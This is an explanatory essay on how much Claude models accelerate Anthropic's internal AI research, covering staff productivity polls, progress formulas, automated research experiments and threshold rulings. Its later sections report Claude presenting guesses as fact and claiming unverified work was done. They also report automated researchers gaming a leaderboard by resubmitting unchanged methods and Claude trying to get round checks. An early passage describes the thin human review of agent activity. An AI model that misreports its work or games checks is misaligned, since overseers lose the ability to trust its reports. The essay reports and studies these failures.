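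As of August, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded Claude's role.

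This index tracks the feedback loop more closely than a share of all merged code does, because it covers only the work of developing AI. It also rose so steeply that moderate grading errors would not erase the increase. But Claude again judged its own contribution, and the index measures who does the work, not how much sooner it is finished. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people still did the slowest ones, which set the pace.

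According to the same publication, human reviewers see little of the agents' activity. In August an automated monitor checked more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system examines work the agents have already done and, as IT之家 reports, flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which people read about 50.

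## The March 2026 estimate of fourfold output, and what it means for the pace of AI progress

*When AI builds itself* also estimates productivity uplift from the judgement of Anthropic's employees instead of from code records. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Staff got an early version on 24 February, and in April the company offered the model only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

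What the fourfold figure means for the pace of AI progress depends on what the staff were estimating, how accurate their estimates were, and how much AI research speeds up when researchers work faster but have the same amount of compute.

### What the poll asked

The figure first appeared in April, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic had surveyed technical staff, whose answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". Nine days later, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) added that the survey was an informal Slack poll, answered by 130 people who chose to take part. The March figure in the June essay almost certainly comes from the same poll, since the model, the number of people and the result all match.

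Staff estimated how their output over the past week compared with what they would have produced without access to AI. They could choose 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, or 20 or more times as much, but not four. The median of 130 answers is the midpoint between the 65th and 66th, so it can be exactly four only if those two answers were three and five. That may have happened, or Anthropic may have used "median" loosely in June for what it had earlier called a geometric mean.

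The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product. For answers of 2, 3 and 10, the ordinary mean is 5 and the geometric mean is about 3.9. A few reports of enormous gains therefore raise the geometric mean less than the ordinary mean, but they still raise it.

Anthropic included an example with the question, telling staff to count only core team projects that they would have worked on with or without AI. This is better than asking about everything they did, because it leaves out dashboards and other extras that nobody would have built by hand. But Anthropic also told them that a quick estimate would do, and asked people who hadn't made meaningful use of Mythos Preview to skip the poll, which probably removed some of the lowest answers. The company says it is very unsure of the number and values the poll more for tracking changes over time. For example, it says staff often did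 different kinds of work when models were weaker, so they have no recent week without AI to compare with.

Anthropic wanted to compare how much Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 each raised output compared with using no AI, but it published only the Mythos Preview result. The comparison would have been more useful because people who exaggerate one model's help probably exaggerate the other's too, so some of the error would cancel out.

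The only published figure for Opus 4.6 comes from a different survey. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a survey of 16 technical staff, who estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%. The mean estimate was 152%, or about 2.5 times the output, and the median was 100%, or twice the output. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude. This time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, and got lower figures.

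A rise from 2.5 to 4 within about two months would be very fast. Some of it is probably real, because Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. But the second group were volunteers, the first were not mainly enthusiasts, and 16 people are too few for a reliable average. People who have just received a better model are also likely to think first of the tasks it has made quick, and only later of those that now take up most of their week.

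### Four things that "four times as productive" could mean

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, objected to the figure. Anthropic had not yet published the wording of the poll, and Greenblatt complained that the public could not tell what the company meant by productivity uplift or how firmly it believed the number. The post distinguishes four meanings of the term.

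| Meaning | The question behind it |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone at the company have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more people, with similar skills and no AI, would the company need? |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
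| Share of work done by AI | What part of the work, such as lines of code, did AI do? |

A serial speedup helps research more than a parallel speedup of the same size. Suppose a project needs four week-long experiments, each designed from the results of the last. A researcher who works four times as fast finishes in a week, while four researchers at normal speed still need about four weeks because only one of them can work at a time.

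Current work acceleration can exceed both by a wide margin. In a hypothetical 40-hour week, an engineer spends 20 hours on core projects that would have taken 30 hours without AI, and 20 hours on extra tools that would have taken 130. All of this work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully report a fourfold speed-up. But if the extra tools are worth only as much to the company as 20 hours of ordinary work, the week's work is worth 50 hours of ordinary work, and the engineer is 1.25 times as productive.

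The share of work done by AI is the hardest of the four to convert into a speed-up, because people may spend much of their time learning enough about the task to instruct the AI. Greenblatt considers having AI do 90% of the work far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

Anthropic limited its question to core projects, so if respondents followed the example, their answers are closer to measuring serial labour acceleration than current work acceleration. But the question asked each person about their own output, while serial labour acceleration covers the whole company, including meetings, planning and thinking. One team's gain may achieve little while that team waits for another.

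Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview accelerated serial labour by a factor of about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. Redwood Research published both figures as imprecise, low-confidence guesses. Greenblatt also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would put the factor closer to 1.5 than to 4. These are one informed person's impressions, not measurements, so they do not refute the poll. The definition still matters a great deal, because a true serial acceleration of 4 would have led Greenblatt to expect AI that automates all of a company's coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already more advanced than it had seemed, and less from the extra speed.

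### What technical workers elsewhere report

METR surveyed technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about several of these meanings separately. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

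In one of its value questions, METR asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, it asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, which is close to parallel labour acceleration. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because people who share work lose some time to coordination, but it found no clear difference. Respondents seem not to have drawn the distinctions that matter for converting their answers into progress. Anthropic's staff, who answered one quick question on Slack, were probably no more careful.

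The survey also gives some idea of how far to trust very high answers. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more, and METR examined each case. In two cases, METR could see public results of the work and was confident that both people had overstated their gain. Two other people gave descriptions that didn't fit what METR knew about the abilities of agents. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought speed or quantity described the gain better than value did. The last two gave too little information to judge. Anthropic's poll also offered answers of 10 and of 20 or more, and such answers raise a geometric mean.

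Respondents outside Anthropic may well gain less from AI than its own staff do. Most lacked access to Mythos Preview, and few build AI models professionally. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. All of these estimates also depend on people judging their own productivity, which they can get wrong. In METR's first developer trial, people who had become slower with AI believed they had become faster. METR recommends that AI companies carefully define what they are measuring, ask about value, and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who see more than one person's work. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic's leaders to give their views on a precisely defined measure, and ideally an outside organisation to run a survey.

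### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt's post includes a simple formula for what a given serial labour acceleration does to the pace of AI progress. It has two steps. The first works out how much faster research goes. If staff work *L* times as fast and have *C* times as much compute for experiments, research speeds up by a factor of

*R* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labour speed and compute doubles research speed. AI tools raise labour speed, *L*, but leave compute, *C*, at 1. Doubling labour speed alone multiplies research speed by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because the researchers have more ideas to test but no more compute to test them with.

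The second step allows for progress that doesn't come from research. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the remaining third to larger training runs, which don't grow merely because staff work faster. The overall pace therefore rises by a factor of

*P* = ⅔ × *R* + ⅓

With a labour acceleration of 4, *R* is 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 and *P* is about 1.76, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. With an acceleration of 1.55, *R* is about 1.27 and *P* about 1.18. Doubling the pace would require research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour acceleration of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

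At a pace of *P*, progress that would normally take two years takes 24/*P* months. A true fourfold acceleration would therefore shorten two years to about thirteen and a half months, while an acceleration of 1.55 would shorten them to a little over twenty. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and considers a labour exponent as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice changes the answer a great deal:

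| Labour exponent | Pace at 1.55 (months saved on 24) | Pace at 4 (months saved on 24) | Labour acceleration needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 (2.1) | 1.34 (6.1) | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 (3.7) | 1.76 (10.4) | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 (4.6) | 2.09 (12.5) | 3.7 |

In the bottom row, a true fourfold acceleration would be enough to double the pace of progress, the rate that Anthropic's AI research threshold gives as its example of dramatic acceleration. In the top row, it would fall far short of doubling it. The value of the exponent therefore matters about as much as whether staff really are four times as fast.

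Other published guesses fall within this range. In a July note on what eight times as much code means for research, METR (2026) suggested that research and development at an AI company would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which it thought could happen within the next year or so. This figure is lower than Greenblatt's 5.3 because it leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. In Greenblatt's formula, research alone doubles in speed at almost the same point, since 3.5^0.55 is close to 2. According to Greenblatt, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and timelines for advanced AI, puts the productivity multiple needed to double overall progress at around 8, which corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.44.

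### Why Anthropic thinks a doubling is much further away

Anthropic's own estimate lies outside that range. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40 times given the observed uplift of 4. The company said it based this on its best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output, which is the same quantity as the exponent on labour, but it did not publish those estimates.

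If all progress came from research, the claim implies that 40 raised to the exponent equals 2, so the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as in Greenblatt's second step, research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which gives an exponent of about 0.25. Both are well below Greenblatt's 0.55 and below 0.3, the lowest value Greenblatt called plausible. Even with these low exponents, a true fourfold acceleration would be important, because it would make progress about 1.3 times as fast and cut more than five months from two years of progress.

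Anthropic does not expect fourfold output to make AI progress four times as fast, mainly because compute is limited. Promising ideas have to be tested at scale before the company can rely on them. Staff who write code four times as fast can prepare four times as many tests, but the computing cluster can run no more than before. Anthropic also expects returns to research effort to diminish over time.

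Fast and capable researchers can, however, make up for some missing compute. They can design smaller experiments that answer the same question, stop unpromising runs earlier and make their code more efficient. Greenblatt's formula, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas production function, assumes that this substitution is always possible to some degree, and that more labour helps by the same proportion however scarce compute becomes. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of up to about thirtyfold, and Anthropic's figure of 40 is above that.

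The alternative is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, like the one that Demirer and colleagues fitted to code and human effort. In the Cobb–Douglas case that elasticity is 1. If it is lower, extra labour helps at first and then hardly at all. With Greenblatt's weights and an elasticity of about 0.56, research speeds up by a factor of

*R* = (0.55*L*^−0.8 + 0.45)^(−1/0.8)

and an *L* of 40 gives an overall pace of about 2, as Anthropic claims. An *L* of 1.55 gives about 1.17, nearly the same as Greenblatt's 1.18, and an *L* of 4 gives about 1.52. Even unlimited labour would raise the pace only to about 2.14. So Anthropic and Greenblatt could agree about the effect of small accelerations and still disagree completely about large ones. Data from a period of small accelerations would hardly help to decide between them.

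Greenblatt was very sceptical that a true serial acceleration of 40 would only double the pace of AI progress, but allowed that Anthropic may mean the pace will double when answers to its loose staff poll reach 40. That reading resolves the disagreement only if staff exaggerate by a larger factor as their answers rise. If a reported 4 corresponds to a true figure of 1.55, and people overstate by the same proportion at every level, a reported 40 would correspond to about 15, still almost three times what Greenblatt thinks a doubling needs. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately, because the company appears to be making safety decisions with a less cautious model than the public ones.

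### Amodei's estimate of the overall speed-up

Dario Amodei has given lower estimates than the staff surveys. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 13 February 2026, he estimated that coding models gave a "15-20% total factor speed up", compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. He said the 5% had been too small to matter, and the effect was only now becoming one of several factors that did. Staff did not yet have Mythos Preview, so the estimate should be compared with the Opus 4.6 survey of the same month, in which the average respondent reported 2.5 times the output.

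These two figures are compatible if Amodei meant the pace of the company's progress as a whole. With the exponents that Anthropic's later claim implies, 2.5 times the output multiplies the pace by 1.17 to 1.19, and the median answer of twice the output multiplies it by 1.13 to 1.14. Greenblatt's formula gives the same 15% to 20% from a smaller gain for staff, a serial labour acceleration of about 1.45 to 1.6, because it gives that gain a stronger effect on progress.

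Anthropic and Greenblatt therefore differ less about the present than the contrast between 4 and 1.55 suggests. With Mythos Preview, the poll figure and Anthropic's implied exponents give a pace of about 1.3, and Greenblatt's guesses give 1.18. They differ more about how close a doubling of the pace is. For Greenblatt, serial labour acceleration would have to grow 3.4-fold, from 1.55 to 5.3. Anthropic says it would have to grow tenfold. Amodei's estimate had at least tripled in six months. If gains of that size continued for another year or two, the pace could become much faster even with the low exponents, though two rough numbers from half a year are a poor basis for a forecast.

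### When a speed-up compounds

All the figures so far describe the pace at one moment. Greenblatt explicitly set aside the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, and the calculation of months saved on two years assumes a constant pace. Each new model makes research faster, but each further improvement may need more research than the last. Whether the feedback loop accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

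To illustrate the possible outcomes, suppose the first generation of a model takes 12 months to develop and each later one needs 25% more research than the one before. Suppose also that compute stays fixed and all progress comes from research.

| Generation | No help from AI | AI doubles research speed once | Each model adds 10% to research speed | Each model adds 50% to research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
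| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 15 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 17.6 | 6.9 |

A single doubling greatly shortens development of the second generation, but the gain has almost disappeared by the fourth, which again takes nearly a year. With a 10% gain from each model, each generation still takes longer than the last. The speed-up compounds only in the final column, where each model increases research speed by more than the growing difficulty reduces it.

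If each model multiplies serial labour acceleration by *s*, the labour exponent is *a*, and each generation needs *d* times as much research as the last, development times shrink when

*s*^*a* > *d*

With a *d* of 1.25 and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, each model would have to make staff about 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. With the exponents implied by Anthropic's claim, the figure would be between about 2.4 and 3.2 times. Scarce compute therefore makes each speed-up smaller and much less likely to compound.

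There is little evidence on how large *s* is. Anthropic's surveys suggest about 1.6 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, though they are hard to compare. The median respondent in METR's survey recalled a value gain from AI of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The gain therefore grows by a factor of about 1.5 in the first year and 1.25 in the second, and since each year brings several new models, the increase per model would be smaller. None of these surveys measures *d*, and if *d* were 1.05 instead of 1.25, much smaller gains from each model would be enough.

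Compute at frontier companies is also growing, which changes the condition. If Anthropic doubled its experiment compute with every generation, then by Greenblatt's formula research would speed up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, without any help from AI. This would more than offset a 25% increase in difficulty, so even modest gains from each model would shorten development further. If the growth in compute slowed, the same gains might only keep the pace level.

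## Tests and projects in which Claude did the research

A researcher chooses a problem, thinks of an experiment, builds and runs it, and decides whether to believe the result. Claude may be very good at one of these tasks and poor at another, but all the calculations above treat research as a single kind of labour that Claude multiplies by some factor. Several experiments from 2026 help to separate the tasks. In some, people fixed the goal and the scoring in advance and Claude only had to find a way to a better score, while in others Claude had to judge which step or project was worth taking on.

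### Making a small model train faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model some code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. An attempt counts only if the new code still passes the correctness tests. The score for one trial is

speed-up = training time with the original code / fastest training time Claude reached

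In its June essay, Anthropic reported an average speed-up of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic described a bug in the test the same month, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. (Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while only a few trusted partners can use Mythos 5.) Training time depends partly on the processor, and the test had been running on machines with several different kinds, so a model's score varied with the hardware. Anthropic reran the test on one kind of processor, about 30 times for each of its recent models.

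| Model | Speed-up first published | Speed-up in the June 2026 re-run | Rough time for a job that first took an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 | 15 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 | 3 min 39 s |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 | 1 min 57 s |
| Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 | 59 s |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 | 71 s |
| Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64 | 110 s |
| Mythos 5 | none | 69.61 | 52 s |

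The re-run's figure should replace the essay's 52, because the re-run compares all the models on the same hardware. The 52 also differs from the 42 that Anthropic lists as the figure it first published for Mythos Preview, and its system card doesn't account for the difference. The trend is nearly the same in both sets of numbers. Mythos Preview scored about 17 times as high as Opus 4 in the essay and about 15 times as high in the re-run.

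None of these numbers measures a speed-up in Anthropic's real training, where a sixtyfold gain would cut a two-month run to one day. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have presumably removed most of the easy waste from the code that trains a frontier model. Multiples also make the later gains look larger than they are. Opus 4 cut about 45 minutes from an hour-long job, while going from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 cut another seven seconds.

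The test shows that Claude can run a long series of small experiments towards a fixed goal, and that it became far better at this within a year. Opus 4.8 was an exception, scoring about a third lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. Anthropic found from the transcripts that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements and considered the result good enough. So even when the goal is fixed, the score depends partly on the model's judgement about when to keep going.

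### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which it left the method entirely to Claude. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which bears on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The result was the share of the gap that a method recovers:

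share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a team of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. In the made-up example, those results would be 64.6% and 79.4% correct. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other as they worked.

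The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents never had to decide what would count as success. The more serious weakness is that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models. The feedback loop depends on improvements that still work in the next Claude, and agents that try many times to raise one score can end up with a method that works only in the set-up where they found it.

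### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried to guard against that problem. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults in the behaviour of small open models to fix, one at a time. The faults included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and answering disguised harmful requests. For each fault, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each proposing a training method, trying it for about half an hour on a single AI chip and posting the score for the others to read.

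On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Shares of 90%, 90% and 0% give a score of zero, so an agent could not make up for failing one benchmark by excelling on the others. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one additional benchmark from them entirely. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

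For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on the secret benchmark. The gains held when the researchers applied their chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the results of the April project, though even the larger models were far smaller than a frontier model.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the people were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person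 working eight hours.

The people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of the agents' advantage is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest score would on average be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so any method that worked at all would have won. Chen and colleagues see in the result a division of labour rather than a direct contest: people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

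In a second, fairer comparison, the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea, which the agents had to try first and could then change or drop, and 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Surprisingly, both groups did about equally well. On problems of this kind, a suggestion from an experienced researcher seems to add little.

But people had already given the agents a good deal of direction through the published research they all read. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which built on an earlier paper by human researchers. When a separate model rejected ideas that were not novel enough, the winning methods did at least as well on the main score. In an audit of the models' behaviour, though, the more novel method did much better on one fault and worse on another.

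The study also includes a small version of the feedback loop. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This shows one Claude model usefully training another, with people setting the target. It is far from aligning a new model from start to finish, because the early version had already had some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the same audit score that the researchers then reported.

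All this was possible because the experiments were quick and needed little compute. An agent that can test an idea in half an hour can try hundreds. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, and testing a fix for them would take much longer and need far more compute. The agents would then lose much of their advantage in how many ideas they can try. The same limits keep a frontier lab from speeding up as much as its staff do.

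### Choosing the next step

These projects all gave Claude a number to improve, but most research decisions come without one. To test Claude on such decisions, Anthropic took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 sessions, it found a moment where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

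The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic had picked moments at which the human chose badly, so the 51% does not mean that Opus 4.5 matched a human researcher. On a second set of 127 moments, where the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

A simple calculation puts the two results together. Suppose every research decision resembled one set or the other, and a share *q* of them were wrong turns. Mythos Preview's suggestion would then be the better one in a share of cases equal to

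0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This exceeds one half only when *q* is above about 0.68, so Anthropic's researchers would have to be wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions for Mythos Preview to be the better guide overall.

Hindsight probably exaggerates the difference between the two sets. The judge knew where the human's choice had led but could only guess where Claude's would have gone. This counts against the human in the first set and in the human's favour in the second. The improvement from one model to the next, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more trustworthy because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. A suggestion that beats their own instinct nearly two times in three is already useful to researchers who know they are stuck, but less useful to those who don't realise they have taken a wrong turn.

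### Judging which research is worth doing

Models do badly at choosing a project, which is a bigger decision than choosing the next step. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals, both written by Claude Opus 4.6, experienced researchers would prefer. Researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who felt strongly confident.

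Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 was therefore only narrowly above chance, and almost all the models fell within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were near chance, although they are among the strongest models at general agentic work.

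Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. If those 74 are among the same 92 pairs, as they appear to be, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this is because models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question when both address the same one.

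The human standard is less reliable than it appears from the 77% agreement rate. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when they had talked and the test kept only confident answers, and to 77% when it kept only clear differences in score. The models had no colleague to discuss the proposals with, and one reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that the resources provided were enough to form a considered opinion. The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the proposals they preferred would have led to better research. It is good evidence that the models lack these researchers' considered taste, but weaker evidence that the models' choices would have led to worse research.

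### What goes wrong in daily use

Even when people choose the project, they need to be able to trust what Claude tells them about it. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its own staff. It had Claude look for clear problems, including mistakes a competent employee would not make, and grouped them by type. In 41 uses, Mythos 5 stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 3, it made up important details.

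In one case, an engineer asked Claude to watch a new release for trouble. Claude checked for only one type of error, found none and reported that all was well, while about 77,000 errors of another type built up. In another case, Claude reported a security problem with how a product stored passwords and keys. When the user doubted this, Claude confirmed that nothing had happened in the test session it had based the claim on.

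Claude presented a guess as fact in 41 of 886 exchanges, or about 4.6%. A research project involves many such exchanges. If each carried that risk independently, 20 of them would have about a 61% chance of including at least one guess presented as fact. The true rate may be higher, because the count covers only mistakes that Claude could recognise in the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic cites these failures as a significant reason for judging that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers.

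In research, a lucky result can look like a discovery. Chen and colleagues checked all 1,601 methods their automated researchers had proposed and found cheating in 39 of them. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. Because the leaderboard ranked methods by score, a re-run that scored higher by chance would look like progress, and one did reach the top three. In a few cases, both in that study and in daily use at Anthropic, Claude also tried to get round a check instead of satisfying it.

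Engineers who are wrongly told that a program works can often find out by running it, but researchers may have no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even well-intentioned AI agents could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains serious mistakes. They argue that much of this research involves loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents and people may miss the same mistakes and wrongly conclude that a new model is safe. The failures at Anthropic lend this some support. In several of them, Claude's report read well, and people discovered it was wrong only after a user doubted it or something broke.

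### Execution has moved faster than judgement

Anthropic wrote in June that AI speeds up its work mostly in engineering execution and less in research judgement. In one of its examples of typical use, a research session of about average value, a researcher had an idea for a new way of steering a model's behaviour. Claude read the existing code, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported the results. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before its release, found that on a more open-ended research task the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

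AI models may have caught up with human experts, though, in at least one part of "research judgement", the design of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) isolates this skill by giving every participant, human or AI, the same model to write the code. The 24 human experts included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results, and only the best attempt counted. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds a human expert baseline. If that holds, a person may no longer be needed to design the experiments once somebody has defined the problem.

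Choosing a research problem seems to be harder for AI models than working on it. Hall and Myers compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The test was in political science, but the models' strengths and weaknesses were much the same as in AI research.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The pattern was somewhat different here, as the models matched researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Broad directions may be easier to infer from existing papers. The method also rewards predicting what people did, so a good idea that nobody had pursued would score badly.

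People still outperform AI models in tests of complete jobs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for Epoch AI, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave those two models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Claude can therefore take over much of a research project once people have supplied a problem and a score they trust. People still have to decide which problem is worth the compute, whether the score measures what they care about, and whether a gain on a small model will carry over to a large one, which is where the April project fell short. How much Anthropic can speed up its research this way depends on how many of its research questions it can turn into problems with a reliable score. Work on making training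 code faster already has such a score, and Chen and colleagues worry that capability work, where feedback is easier to get, could outpace alignment work.

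## Anthropic's rulings on whether Claude is dramatically speeding AI research

Whenever Anthropic finishes a new model, it has to decide from evidence of this kind whether the model has crossed the company's AI research threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace the whole research staff or if AI has doubled the pace of progress. From February to September 2026, Anthropic concluded each time that the new model had not crossed it. Its reasons changed a good deal over those months, mainly because the tests it had relied on stopped being informative.

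Those tests were a suite of automated research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. A model that failed them clearly lacked the skills to accelerate research, so Anthropic used them to rule models out. Passing was weaker evidence, because a model can do well on short tasks with a clear score and still be a poor researcher. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its models were passing most of the suite, so the company turned to its employees' opinions.

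### Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic also asked the 16 technical staff who estimated their productivity gain from Opus 4.6 whether modest improvements to its scaffolding could make it a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and the other five gave higher answers.

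Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier standard, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never given a direct answer, and Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no.

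These details come from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for which METR saw the survey questions and other unpublished material. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. In May 2026, METR published both the original review and a version that allows for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended reading the original.

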